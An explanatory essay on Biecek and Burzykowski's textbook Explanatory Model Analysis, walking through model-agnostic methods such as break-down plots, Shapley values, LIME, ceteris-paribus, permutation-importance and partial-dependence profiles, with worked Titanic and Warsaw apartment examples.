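# Explanatory Model Analysis: Biecek and Burzykowski's book on explaining predictive models

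## What the book is and how it is arranged

*Explanatory Model Analysis* (2021), by Przemysław Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski, is a textbook on how to find out what a trained predictive model does. A predictive model is a rule, fitted to data, that estimates one variable from the known values of others. For example, it might estimate a patient's risk of heart attack from their age, sex and smoking habits. Twelve of the book's chapters each present one method, or a small family of methods, for examining such models, with the mathematics, a worked example and code in R and Python. CRC Press publishes the book, and the authors also keep the text free online.

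The publisher's note for *Explanatory Model Analysis* describes Biecek as professor of human-oriented machine learning at the Warsaw University of Technology and a principal data scientist at Samsung's research institute in Poland, and Burzykowski as professor of biostatistics at Hasselt University in Belgium and vice-president for research at the International Drug Development Institute. The book reflects the statistical side of their partnership. It calls a model's inputs explanatory variables, where machine-learning researchers say features, and much of its model checking relies on residuals, the observed values minus the predicted ones.

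Biecek and Burzykowski wrote much of the book in public. Biecek's 2018 conference talk, *Visualize, Explore and Explain Predictive ML Models*, already pointed to an online book about his software. In May 2019, *Make it explainable!*, a post on Biecek's blog SmarterPoland.pl, linked to an early version of the joint book, which the two had begun about a year before. Another post on the blog, *Learn about XAI in R with "Predictive Models"*, gives the working title as *Predictive Models: Explore, Explain, and Debug*. The online edition is dated 12 December 2020, and *Explanatory Model Analysis* came out in hardback in March 2021 and in paperback in September 2022. Old drafts with different chapter numbers are still online, so "chapter 7" in a draft may cover a different method from chapter 7 in print.

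### Black boxes and the supposed bottleneck

In the draft *Introduction*, Biecek and Burzykowski define a black-box model as one with so many coefficients, or such complex mathematics, that nobody can tell from its structure how it will behave. They set no strict threshold, but guess that for most people it is closer to 10 coefficients than to 100. A glass-box model is simple enough to read directly. Their smallest example is the body-mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, with cut-offs at 18 and 25. Anyone can work out how losing five kilos would change the result. Even a model from a simple family is hard to read if it is large enough, such as a decision tree with hundreds of nodes or a linear regression with hundreds of coefficients.

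The book covers only model-agnostic methods, which need just a model's inputs and outputs and so work on any structure. Biecek and Burzykowski leave out tools made for particular kinds of model, such as diagnostic plots for linear regression and saliency maps for neural networks, because an analyst cannot easily use them to compare models with different structures, and a new kind of model may have no such tools. Sometimes the analyst also cannot see inside the model and can only send it inputs through a query interface.

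The book's methods require a model that takes a fixed list of variables, *x*, for each case and returns a single real number, *f(x)*, such as a price or a probability. Biecek and Burzykowski warn that this form may not suit models whose output depends on earlier inputs, or models that generate text or images.

The publisher's description of *Explanatory Model Analysis* motivates the book by claiming that the "true bottleneck in predictive modelling" is now a lack of tools for exploring models, explaining their predictions and finding their weaknesses. Data, computing power, algorithms and flexible models are no longer the bottleneck. The draft supports this claim largely with a list of failures. Oncologists criticised IBM's Watson for Oncology for unsafe recommendations, Amazon's CV-screening system was biased against women, and Google's flu model was less accurate after two years than at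 the start. These cases show that organisations used models without checking them well enough. They are weaker evidence that the tools for checking did not exist, since anyone could find the flu model's errors by comparing its predictions with recorded illness, which takes no new method.

The authors also base their case on how the work of modelling is changing. Classical statisticians spent most of their effort understanding the subject and choosing variables accordingly, and machine learning shifted that effort to computation. As software takes over more of the data exploration and model fitting, Biecek and Burzykowski expect validation to be left to people, with each check informing the next version of the model. Although this is only a forecast, it explains the book's choice of subject better than the list of scandals does.

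### Three requirements for every prediction

Borrowing the form of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, Biecek and Burzykowski set three requirements that a model should meet for each prediction it makes:

- Validation: one should be able to verify how strong the evidence for the prediction is.
- Justification: one should be able to tell which variables drove the prediction and how much each of them mattered.
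- Speculation: one should be able to understand how the prediction would change if the input variables changed.

A small decision tree in the draft meets all three by design. It sorts melanoma patients into three groups with different odds of survival, based on tumour thickness and the presence of immune cells in the tumour. Each node shows how many patients it contains, so the reader can see if a forecast rests on only five people (validation). The path from the top of the tree to a patient's group shows which variables determined the forecast (justification). The reader can follow the other branch to see what the forecast would have been for a thinner tumour (speculation).

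A black-box model has no path to follow, so the same questions are harder to answer. The chapter that opens the second part of *Explanatory Model Analysis* gives examples about predicting heart attacks. An analyst might ask how much age, sex and smoking each contributed to a patient's score, what the risk would be if the patient smoked half as many cigarettes, or what drove the wrong prediction when a patient with a very low score has a heart attack. Inputs and outputs are enough to answer the first two questions, which concern justification and speculation. The third concerns validation, so the analyst also needs cases whose real outcomes are known.

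### The pyramid

Biecek and Burzykowski arrange their methods in a two-sided figure. They call it a "stack" in the draft introduction, but Biecek (2020) calls it the "XAI/EMA pyramid" in *DALEX v 1.0 and the Explanatory Model Analysis*. XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence and EMA for the book's title. The caption on Biecek's web page about *Explanatory Model Analysis* uses neither word. "Pyramid" suits the figure because each side starts with a single number at the top and broadens into more detailed questions below.

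The left side covers the model's prediction for one case (the instance level), and the right side covers its behaviour over a whole set of cases (the dataset level).

| Question | One prediction | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| What is the result? | The prediction itself | Measures of performance, such as mean squared error |
| Which variables matter? | Break-down plots, SHAP, LIME | Permutation importance |
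| What happens as a variable changes? | Ceteris-paribus profiles | Partial-dependence and accumulated-local profiles |
| Where does the model fit badly? | Local diagnostics | Residual diagnostics |

Most of the methods in the second row on the left produce attributions. An attribution is the share of one prediction's distance from the average prediction that the method assigns to one variable, so that

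*f(x)* = average prediction + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₚ,

with one share *v* for each of the *p* variables. Such a sum is awkward where the model contains an interaction, that is, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. If being male lowers a man's predicted chance of survival far more than a boy's, no single number is "the" effect of being male. The profiles in the third row are curves that show how predictions change as one variable varies. LIME sits a little uneasily in the second row, because it works by fitting a simple model around the case in question, and the printed book treats that as an approach of its own.

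Biecek works down the left side with a model of footballers' market values, fitted to data from FIFA 19. The model predicts a value of about 47.9 million euros for Cristiano Ronaldo. In the second layer, attributions show that his near-perfect ball control raises the prediction and his age lowers it. The profile for age then shows the prediction dropping for players over 30. The diagnostics in the fourth layer give good reason to trust this prediction less than most, which an analyst who stopped at the second layer would miss. Residuals spread much more widely among players similar to Ronaldo than among players in general.

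Biecek points out that interpretability has no fixed mathematical definition, and he does not look for one explanation that reveals everything. He intends the analyst to use the scheme to explore a model step by step, and he considers it a perfectly good result if the analyst ends up with more doubts about the model than at the start.

The table of contents follows the figure. *Explanatory Model Analysis* has four parts: an introduction (62 pages), the instance level (105 pages), the dataset level (98 pages) and use-cases (30 pages). The last part applies the whole sequence to the football data. Nearly every method chapter in the printed book has the same plan: an introduction, an informal account of the intuition, the method in mathematical form, an example, the pros and cons, and code for R and then Python. According to the draft, readers who do not want the mathematics or the code can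 skip those sections.

### The Titanic, two invented passengers and a thousand simulated flats

Most instance-level examples use records of the people aboard the Titanic. The chapter *Datasets and models* describes data on 1,317 passengers and 890 crew, 2,207 people in total. The data include each person's sex, age, class or crew duty, port of embarkation, home country, fare, number of relatives aboard and survival status. The chapter's list of variables swaps the percentages for survival and death; 67.8% of the people died. Women, children under five, and people in first and second class survived more often than others.

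Biecek and Burzykowski fit four models to these data, each estimating the probability that a person survived. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability. A random forest combines many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data and limited to a few randomly chosen variables at each split. Its estimate is the share of trees that predict survival. Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but grows them one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates survivors from the dead.

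The authors then invent two passengers. Johnny D is an eight-year-old boy travelling in first class without parents or siblings, who boarded at Southampton on a 72-pound ticket. Henry, aged 47, also travels alone in first class, but boarded at Cherbourg and paid 25 pounds. The R versions of the models give them these chances of survival:

| Model | Johnny D | Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.43 |
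| Random forest | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Support vector machine | 0.22 | 0.18 |

All four models give Henry a lower prediction than Johnny D, but their predictions for Johnny D range from 0.22 to 0.77. The later chapters can explore this spread, and knowing why the models differ may help in deciding which to trust. The Python versions use different settings and give different numbers from those in the table (gradient boosting gives Johnny D 0.84, for example).

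Biecek and Burzykowski take a shortcut by fitting each Titanic model to all the data and then examining it on the same data. Their reason is that they care about how a model arrives at its predictions, not how good those predictions are. This does little harm when showing how a method works, but any measure of accuracy taken this way would overstate how well the models predict.

Biecek and Burzykowski are stricter with their other main dataset, which they use mostly in the dataset-level chapters. It consists of 1,000 simulated apartments that match key characteristics of real ones in Warsaw. Models predict the price per square metre from the year of construction, floor area, storey, number of rooms and district, and another 9,000 apartments are used for testing. Biecek and Burzykowski built the data so that two very different models would perform equally well. The root-mean-square error (the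 square root of the average squared residual) is 283.1 euros for linear regression and 283.0 for a random forest.

### Whether to explain black boxes or avoid them

There seems to be little reason to use a random forest when a readable regression predicts as well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued more generally in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and build interpretable models instead. She reasons that an explanation that always agreed with the black box would be equivalent to it, making the black box unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it usually cannot tell which. Rudin also denies that accuracy generally requires complexity, at least for tables of meaningful variables. In her best-known example, a few if-then rules about age, sex and criminal record predict rearrest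 about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

Biecek and Burzykowski accept in the draft *Introduction* that interpretable models are one way to meet their three requirements. They justify taking the other way in a single sentence, on the grounds that transparency may reduce performance. Dandl, Biecek and colleagues make a stronger claim in *Model Interpretation*, a chapter of another textbook, that high predictive performance often means less interpretability. Neither text specifies how large the loss is or on what kind of data to expect it, and the disagreement depends on both. In Biecek and Burzykowski's own apartment data the loss is a tenth of a euro, but they designed the data to give that result, so the example cannot show how common such small losses are.

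The apartments example supports a better argument than the one about accuracy. Biecek and Burzykowski promise that exploring the two models will show the strengths and weaknesses of each, and that an analyst can use these findings to build a new model that beats both. On this view, the black box can help an analyst find out what a simpler model has missed, even if nobody uses it as the final model. Rudin's argument gives no reason to object to that use.

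Rudin's point about unfaithful explanations applies more to some methods in the pyramid than to others. It applies directly to LIME, which replaces the complex model with a simple one. A ceteris-paribus profile plots the black box's own outputs, so the values it shows are accurate, but it doesn't show what happens when two variables change together. Attributions fall somewhere in between, because the shares add up correctly but a few numbers can hide an interaction.

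Rudin's advice to fit a readable model first and then see what a black box adds seems the right place to start for someone who has the data and can choose any model. The case for model-agnostic methods is strongest for an auditor who can't choose the model because they have to assess another organisation's through a query interface.

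## Explaining a single prediction

The random forest predicts a 0.422 chance that Johnny D, the invented eight-year-old in first class, would survive the Titanic. Its average prediction for the 2,207 people aboard is 0.235. Break-down plots, which Staniak and Biecek (2018) introduced in *Explanations of Model Predictions with live and breakDown Packages*, divide the difference of 0.187 among the model's seven explanatory variables.

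### Break-down plots

To find the share for age, the analyst changes every age in the data to eight and runs the altered records through the model. The average prediction rises from 0.235 to 0.505, so age gets +0.270. The analyst then keeps every age at eight and moves everyone into first class. The average rises to 0.591, so class gets +0.086. Changing every fare to 72 pounds lowers the average by 0.046, and making everyone male lowers it by another 0.083. The last three changes (boarding at Southampton, no siblings or spouse aboard, no parents or children aboard) lower it by 0.003, 0.006 and 0.030. All 2,207 records are now copies of Johnny D's, so the average equals his prediction, 0.422.

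Write Δ(*j* | *S*) for the change in the average prediction when the analyst sets variable *j* to the case's own value, having already set the variables in *S*. The contribution of variable *j* is

*v*(*j*) = Δ(*j* | the variables set before *j*).

These contributions always add up to the prediction minus the average, a property that Biecek and Burzykowski call local accuracy. In a linear model with independent variables, the contribution of variable *j*, *v*(*j*), is its coefficient multiplied by the case's value minus the variable's mean.

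The analyst still has to choose an order. Biecek and Burzykowski calculate each variable's effect on its own, Δ(*j* | ∅), and set the variables with the largest effects first, ignoring the sign. So *j* comes after every variable *k* for which |Δ(*k* | ∅)| > |Δ(*j* | ∅)|. An online draft has this inequality backwards. For Johnny D the effects are +0.270 for age, +0.185 for class, +0.143 for fare and −0.125 for gender, with the other three close to zero.

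### When the order changes the answer

Class contributes +0.185 on its own but only +0.086 after age. In the draft chapter *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, Biecek and Burzykowski give a more extreme example, using the survival records with no model involved. Of the men and boys aboard, 20.5% survived, compared with 13.5% of those in second class and 40.7% of boys up to 16. But 11 of the 12 boys in second class survived (91.7%).

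An analyst who starts with class finds that second class lowered a boy's chances of survival by 7 percentage points and that being a boy then raised them by 78. One who starts with age finds that being a boy added 20 points and second class then added 51. Both calculations are correct, but second class lowers the boy's chances in the first and raises them in the second. Adding the separate effects of class (−7 points) and age (+20 points) predicts a survival rate of only 33.7%, which is 58 points too low because it leaves out the effect of being both a boy and in second class.

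One remedy is to give such a combination its own bar in the plot. The method comes from Gosiewska and Biecek, who took a blunt line on the problem in the title of their paper, *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019). For each pair of variables the analyst calculates a net interaction,

*I*(*i*, *j*) = Δ({*i*, *j*} | ∅) − Δ(*i* | ∅) − Δ(*j* | ∅),

and ranks pairs and single variables together by size. For Johnny D, class alone adds 0.185 and fare alone adds 0.143, but setting both adds only 0.098, so the net interaction is about −0.23. The reason is that 72 pounds was a high fare for the ship as a whole but below the median for first class. Together the two values describe a cheap first-class ticket. The new plot replaces the separate bars for class (+0.086) and fare (−0.046) with one bar of +0.039.

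This is an improvement, but the plot still leaves out the interaction between fare and age, because the procedure has already used both variables. That interaction contributes −0.164, a larger effect than gender has on its own. Biecek and Burzykowski add that the ranking involves no test of statistical significance, so in a small dataset it may pick out interactions that are just noise. The number of effects to calculate also grows quickly, from 28 for seven variables to 5,050 for a hundred.

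### Shapley values

Another remedy is to try every order and take the average. This gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied it to predictive models in 2010, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee made it popular in 2017 with their software, SHAP. With *p* variables,

φ(*j*) = (1/*p*!) × the sum, over all *p*! orders, of Δ(*j* | the variables set before *j*).

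Seven variables have 5,040 possible orders. The authors' software samples 25 of them by default.

In *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Biecek and Burzykowski list four properties that carry over from game theory:

- Symmetry: two variables that make the same difference in every situation get equal values.
- Dummy feature: a variable that never makes a difference gets zero.
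- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.
- Local accuracy: the values add up to the prediction minus the average.

The table compares the results for Johnny D.

| Variable | Effect on its own | Break-down | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 8 | +0.270 | +0.270 | +0.2525 |
| First class | +0.185 | +0.086 | +0.0246 |
| Fare 72 pounds | +0.143 | −0.046 | +0.0140 |
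| Male | −0.125 | −0.083 | −0.0943 |
| Southampton | −0.011 | −0.003 | −0.0032 |
| No siblings or spouse | +0.008 | −0.006 | +0.0027 |
| No parents or children | −0.003 | −0.030 | −0.0097 |
| Sum (before rounding) | +0.467 | +0.187 | +0.187 |

The break-down contributions and the Shapley values each add up to the gap of 0.187. (The chapter's text gives −0.0908 for gender, but only the −0.0943 in its table fits the sum.) The separate effects add up to two and a half times as much, partly because the advantage of an expensive ticket appears twice, under both class and fare.

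Fare is negative in one column and positive in the next because its contribution depends on whether class is set before it. Setting everyone's fare to 72 pounds raises the average prediction by 0.143 if nothing else has changed, but lowers it by 0.087 if everyone is already in first class. Likewise, setting everyone's class to first raises the average by 0.185 on its own, but lowers it by 0.045 if fare is already set. The Shapley values for both are small because they average positive and negative contributions, so someone who saw only those values would wrongly conclude that fare and class hardly mattered.

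Biecek and Burzykowski advise caution with these two values and plot the spread of contributions across the 25 orders to show the problem. Age has a positive contribution in all 25 orders and gender has a negative one, so their signs are much more reliable. They also make a more basic objection. The aim in a game is to divide the winnings among the players, but an analyst wants to know how the variables affect the prediction, which doesn't require giving each one a separate share.

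### Setting values or selecting cases

Biecek and Burzykowski write each step of these methods as a conditional expectation, E[*f*(*X*) | *X*₁ = *x*₁, …], which normally means the average over cases that have those values. Their procedure instead overwrites the values in every record before averaging. R-bloggers' *BASIC XAI with DALEX* (2020), a tutorial for the authors' software, describes the version that matches the notation, which averages the predictions for apartments built in 1953, then for only those that are also 25 square metres, and so on.

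The two procedures agree if the variables are independent, but class and fare are not. Selecting the people who paid about 72 pounds would leave few outside first class. Overwriting everyone's fare also assigns 72 pounds to the engine-room crew, so the +0.143 for fare is partly an average of the model's predictions for people with such mismatched fares.

Selecting soon leaves too few cases, since there can't have been many eight-year-olds in first class. It can also give a contribution to a variable the model doesn't use. Suppose a model uses only class. People with expensive tickets would still have a high average prediction, because most of them were in first class, so fare would get a positive contribution. Overwriting gives fare exactly zero, as the dummy property seems to require.

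Overwriting therefore seems the better choice for finding out what a model does with its inputs, though readers can't tell from the notation that the authors chose it. *Summary of Instance-level Exploration* concedes that correlated variables can make the results "misleading or unrealistic", and suggests changing such variables together in blocks. For Johnny D, this would mean setting class and fare in one step.

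### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, fits a second, simpler model that imitates the black box around one case. Christoph Molnar, in *LIME*, a chapter of his own online textbook, asks readers to forget the training data and imagine having only a box that they can query as often as they like. The procedure is:

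1. Describe the case with a few simple variables, often yes-or-no ones such as "aged 22 or under".
2. Create artificial cases by randomly changing those variables.
3. Get the black box's prediction for each artificial case.
4. Give each artificial case a weight, which is larger the closer it is to the real one.
5. Fit a small model to the weighted predictions, usually with LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero.

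Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*),

where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the black box *f*, π supplies the weights, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The usual choice of *L*, as in Politecnico di Torino's *XAI 05 local surrogate* (2024), is a weighted squared error: the sum of π(*z*)[*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² over the artificial cases *z*.

A book club reran the Johnny D example on the authors' stored random forest. In its notes, R4DS's *Code Examples in R*, the fitted model is

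0.557 − 0.395 (male) + 0.173 (aged 22 or under) + 0.146 (first class) = 0.481.

The forest's real prediction is 0.422, so the imitation is off by 0.059 for the case it should explain. It accounts for about 61% of the variation in the forest's predictions for the artificial cases (R² = 0.613). LIME does not guarantee local accuracy, so users need to check the fit before they read the coefficients.

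The explanation also changes with the software. The club tried localModel, a variant from the authors' own group that ModelOriented's *Methodology behind localModel package* describes. It cuts age at 15.36 years and groups first class with second class and deck crew. A third package, iml, has fare in its top three but not age. R4DS suggests that correlations between age, gender and class may be part of the reason. The packages also recode the variables differently, which alone could produce different answers.

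The deeper difficulty is deciding which cases count as nearby. Most versions turn distance into weight with a bell-shaped curve, and the user chooses its width. With a narrow curve only very close cases count, while a wide one lets distant cases in, as Grala and Kurnicka point out in *LIME*, a set of student slides based partly on the book. There is no general rule for choosing the right width, and changing it can reverse an explanation. In a table of passengers, the user must also decide how many years' difference in age should count as much as a difference in sex.

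LIME is more convincing for images. The slides include a neural network that takes 178,608 numbers for each picture. LIME groups the pixels into 100 patches and switches patches on and off, so the explanation is a handful of patches, which a person can read more easily than a Shapley value for every pixel. Biecek and Burzykowski likewise recommend LIME mainly for models with very many variables, but warn that a short explanation of a very complex model may mislead.

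### Ceteris-paribus profiles

Attributions and LIME show which variables mattered, and an analyst who wants to know what would happen if one of them changed can simply change it. A ceteris-paribus profile ("other things held constant") plots

*h*(*z*) = *f*(the case, with variable *j* set to *z*)

for every plausible value *z*. In the draft chapter *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, the random forest gives Henry, the 47-year-old man in first class, a 0.246 chance of survival. If the analyst changes only his class, the prediction falls to 0.054 in second class and 0.100 in third. It rises to 0.454 if he becomes a member of the deck crew.

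Henry would not necessarily have been safer as a sailor. The altered record describes a sailor who boarded at Cherbourg with a 25-pound ticket, and there may have been nobody like that on the ship. Even when a record is realistic, the prediction reflects which groups survived more often, not why they did. Biecek and Burzykowski illustrate this with a model that predicts survival for lung-cancer patients. A profile shows how the prediction would change with a different treatment, but working out the effect on the patient's survival requires a causal model. If doctors gave the strongest treatment to the sickest patients, for instance, a model might associate a helpful treatment with early death.

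A model with many variables produces too many profiles to inspect, so *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations* ranks the variables by oscillation, the average absolute distance between a variable's profile and the actual prediction, E|*h*(*X*ⱼ) − *f*(*x*)|. For Henry, with equal weight on each value, gender scores 0.337, number of siblings or spouses 0.169, age 0.167 and class 0.143. The score for siblings or spouses is inflated because a few people had many relatives aboard and most had none. Weighting the values by how common they are lowers that variable's rank. Oscillations have no sign and do not add up to the prediction.

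They can also differ sharply from attributions. Gender has two values, and Henry's own contributes a distance of zero, so an average distance of 0.337 means that the prediction for the other value is 0.674 away from his. The forest would give a woman with Henry's other details a 0.92 chance of survival. Yet Henry's Shapley value for being male is only −0.127, because 1,716 of the 2,207 people aboard were male and making everyone male alters fewer than a quarter of the records. The Shapley value compares Henry with the ship's average, whereas the profile compares him with a woman. The same difference explains much of the gap between Johnny D's LIME coefficient for being male, −0.395, and his Shapley value, −0.094.

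An example from the oscillations chapter shows that a variable can have a nonzero Shapley value even when changing it would not change the prediction. The model is *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, with both variables between 0 and 1, and the case is *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 1. Because *x*₁ is 0, the prediction is zero for any value of *x*₂, so the oscillation of *x*₂ is zero. If both variables are independent and uniformly distributed, the average prediction is 0.25. Setting *x*₂ to 1 first raises the average to 0.5, and setting it after *x*₁ changes nothing, so its Shapley value is the mean of 0.25 and 0, which is +0.125. This value correctly describes how the case differs from the average, but it would mislead anyone looking for a variable to change.

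### Checking the neighbourhood

None of these methods shows whether the prediction is any good. To judge that, Biecek and Burzykowski look at similar real cases in *Local-diagnostics Plots*. They find that about 20 are usually enough. By default, they measure similarity by scaling the difference in each variable to that variable's range, then averaging across all the variables.

A local-fidelity plot compares the neighbours' residuals with those of the other observations. In the apartment data, the random forest's residuals centre on zero overall but on about 500 euros for the 25 neighbours of one apartment, so the model underestimates prices for apartments like it. A local-stability plot shows the neighbours' ceteris-paribus profiles on one chart. Henry's neighbours have similar profiles for age, but the profiles of Johnny D's neighbours lie far apart, which suggests that a small change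 in his details could change his prediction a lot. His neighbours' residuals are both positive and negative, so there is no clear sign of bias.

Biecek and Burzykowski finally use the methods to choose among their four Titanic models, whose predictions for Johnny D differ widely. They distrust gradient boosting because its profiles jump up and down, a sign of overfitting. Contributions in the random forest vary a lot with the order of the variables, which suggests interactions that additive explanations would hide. They fault the support vector machine for missing young passengers' better chances of survival, although they also write that all four models' predictions fall with age. They recommend the remaining model, logistic regression.

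Their reasons are sensible, but they object to the forest mainly because it is hard to explain. Interactions may be real, as the boys in second class show, and a model that captures them could predict better. Only a test on passengers who were not in the training data could settle whether it does.

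## Explaining a model across a whole dataset

The apartment data allow the kind of test that the Titanic models lack, because Biecek and Burzykowski score the models on apartments that played no part in fitting them. For prices they use the root-mean-square error,

RMSE = √[(1/*n*) × the sum of (observed price − predicted price)²].

Squaring keeps positive and negative residuals from cancelling out. It also gives large errors extra weight, so one error of 400 euros counts as much as four of 200. Taking the square root converts the result back to euros per square metre. Both models have an error of about 283 euros, roughly 8% of the average price.

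Two models can reach the same score with quite different errors. *Datasets and models* gives the real and predicted prices of the first six test apartments, which produce these residuals in euros:

| Real price | Linear regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 4,644 | −176 | +430 |
| 3,082 | −211 | −96 |
| 2,498 | −220 | −198 |
| 2,735 | −188 | −10 |
| 2,781 | −193 | −170 |
| 2,936 | +409 | −63 |

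The forest's predictions are closer to the actual prices for five of the six flats, but its prediction for the most expensive flat is 430 euros too low. R4DS's notes, *Apartment-prices*, report more generally that the forest's errors are usually smaller than the regression's, but that a few are very large. Oddly, the regression's errors are all close to either −200 or +400 euros.

According to the *Apartments Data* page in the documentation for DALEX, the authors' software, this deliberate tie was inspired by Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that give almost the same regression line but look very different when plotted.

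### Permutation importance

To find out which variables a model relies on, an analyst can scramble them one at a time and see how much worse the predictions get. Leo Breiman did this for random forests. Aaron Fisher, Francesca Dominici and Cynthia Rudin (the same Rudin who argues against explaining black boxes) described a version for any model. In *Variable-importance Measures*, the steps are:

1. Calculate the model's error on the original data, *L*⁰.
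2. Shuffle the values of variable *j* among the cases and leave everything else in place.
3. Run the altered records through the same model, without refitting it.
4. Calculate the new error, *L*\*ⱼ.
5. Take the difference, *L*\*ⱼ − *L*⁰, or the ratio, *L*\*ⱼ / *L*⁰, as the importance of variable *j*.

An earlier draft of the chapter, *Variable’s Importance*, has these results for the linear regression:

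| Shuffled variable | RMSE | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 281.8 | – |
| Construction year | 281.8 | 0.0 |
| Number of rooms | 293.8 | 12.0 |
| Storey | 486.1 | 204.2 |
| Floor area | 614.4 | 332.6 |
| District | 1,018.9 | 737.0 |

(The starting error is slightly below the 283.1 for the full test set, probably because the software uses a random sample of 1,000 apartments by default.)

District, floor area and storey are also the three most important variables for the random forest, in that order. Unlike the regression, the forest makes some use of construction year, which ranks fourth. The regression's zero for construction year therefore shows only that the regression does not use it, and an analyst would be wrong to drop the variable for that reason.

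The scores depend partly on chance, since a shuffle may happen to give many apartments values close to their own. With a single shuffle, even listing the variables in a different order changes the scores slightly, because each variable then gets a different shuffle. The software repeats the shuffle 10 times by default and averages the results, and Biecek and Burzykowski repeat it 50 times for the apartments.

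The scores also depend on the measure of error. For the Titanic models, Biecek and Burzykowski use 1 − AUC, where AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher score than a randomly chosen victim. Gender is the most important variable in the random forest, gradient boosting and logistic regression models, followed by class and age. Fare matters in the random forest but not in the logistic regression. Because fare and class contain much of the same information, a model can rely on either or both, and shuffling only one may barely increase the error. Biecek and Burzykowski suggest shuffling the two together to measure the overall importance of wealth.

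### Partial-dependence profiles

An importance score has no direction, so it can't show whether older flats cost more or less. A partial-dependence profile can. It is the average of the ceteris-paribus profiles of all *n* cases:

PD(*z*) = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all cases, of *f*(the case, with variable *j* set to *z*).

Jerome Friedman introduced these profiles in his work on gradient boosting. Johnny D's break-down plot already showed one point on such a profile, the forest's average prediction of 0.505 when the analyst set everyone's age to eight. Repeating that step for every other age gives the whole profile.

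In *Partial-dependence Profiles*, the forest's curve for construction year is U-shaped, with the highest prices for very old and very new buildings. Biecek and Burzykowski built this effect into the data to reflect the poor materials used in rapid construction after the Second World War. The regression has a single coefficient for construction year, so its profile is a straight line, and the best-fitting straight line through a U can be almost flat. This explains why shuffling the variable did not make the regression's predictions worse.

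For floor area, both models give a roughly straight line, but the forest's is less steep. When a rigid model and a flexible one give similar shapes, Biecek and Burzykowski take it as some evidence that the flexible one has not overfitted. They also say that the flexible model may show how to improve the rigid one if the shapes differ.

An average is a good summary only if the individual profiles have similar shapes. If a model has no interactions, the profiles are all parallel, so the average has the same shape as each one. Interactions can make the profiles cross. For example, if predictions rose with age for half the people and fell equally for the other half, the average would be flat.

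The Titanic forest has a milder case of this problem. Its average profile for age drops sharply between 2 and 18. To see whether that holds for everyone, Biecek and Burzykowski take the profiles of 100 people, measure the distance between each pair of curves and group the closest together. This gives three clusters. The profiles in one drop steeply before 18, those in another decline almost steadily with age, and those in the third hardly change. The clusters come without labels, so the analyst still has to find out who is in them.

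An analyst who already suspects a particular variable can average within its groups instead. Separate profiles for men and women show that the forest's predictions are fairly stable across ages for women but vary much more for men, as one would expect if women had priority for the lifeboats at any age and males only as children.

The same checks on the apartments data show no such differences. The profiles for construction year are U-shaped in all three clusters, and the profiles for the ten districts are roughly parallel, with the one for the city centre, Śródmieście, far above the others.

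### Tiny flats with five rooms

Partial dependence sets a variable to the same value for every case, even when that value is implausible for the case. Larger flats usually have more rooms, but the profile for number of rooms includes predictions for a 20-square-metre flat with five rooms. Nothing in the training data indicates what such a flat should cost, so the model's prediction may be arbitrary.

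*Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* has a small example in which the average goes badly wrong. The model is *f* = (*x*₁ + 1) × *x*₂, and the data are eight evenly spaced cases from −1 to 1 in which *x*₂ always equals *x*₁. The partial-dependence profile for *x*₁ is

PD(*z*) = (*z* + 1) × the average of *x*₂ = (*z* + 1) × 0 = 0.

Raising *x*₁ raises the prediction when *x*₂ is positive and lowers it when *x*₂ is negative, but the profile is a flat line, as if *x*₁ had no effect.

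One possible fix is to average only over cases whose real value of *x*₁ is close to *z*, instead of overwriting *x*₁. The resulting local-dependence profile is *z*(*z* + 1). But *x*₂ changes whenever *x*₁ does, so this curve mixes the effects of both variables. A local-dependence profile for floor area would likewise include the effect of having more rooms.

Accumulated local profiles, which come from Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu, average changes in the prediction rather than the predictions themselves:

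AL(*z*) = ∫ E[∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ | *X*ⱼ = *u*] d*u* + *c*,

with the integral running from the lowest value of the variable up to *z*. The constant *c* only moves the curve up or down. In practice the analyst cuts the variable's range into intervals. Within each interval, the analyst moves the variable from the lower edge to the upper edge for the cases that belong there, averages the changes in their predictions, and then adds up these averages from left to right. No case moves far from its real value. With four intervals, the example works out as follows:

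| Interval for *x*₁ | *x*₂ in its two cases | Average change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | −1, −0.71 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| −0.5 to 0 | −0.43, −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.57 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.14, 0.43 | +0.14 | −0.43 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.71, 1 | +0.43 | 0 |

The exact curve is (*z*² − 1)/2 + *c*, which falls and then rises by the same amount. It averages zero when *c* is +1/3, but the online chapter has −1/3. With *c* = 0, the matching curve for *x*₂ is (*z* + 1)²/2. The two curves add up to *z*(*z* + 1), the model's actual predictions for these data, so the method has divided the combined effect between the two variables.

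The division is still easy to misread. The profile for *x*₁ starts and ends at the same height, yet for a case with *x*₂ = 1, moving *x*₁ from −1 to 1 raises the prediction from 0 to 2. Biecek and Burzykowski acknowledge that when the model contains an interaction, the effect of *x*₂ remains in the profile for *x*₁. The analyst also has to choose intervals wide enough to contain enough cases for a reliable average, but narrow enough to avoid the unrealistic combinations.

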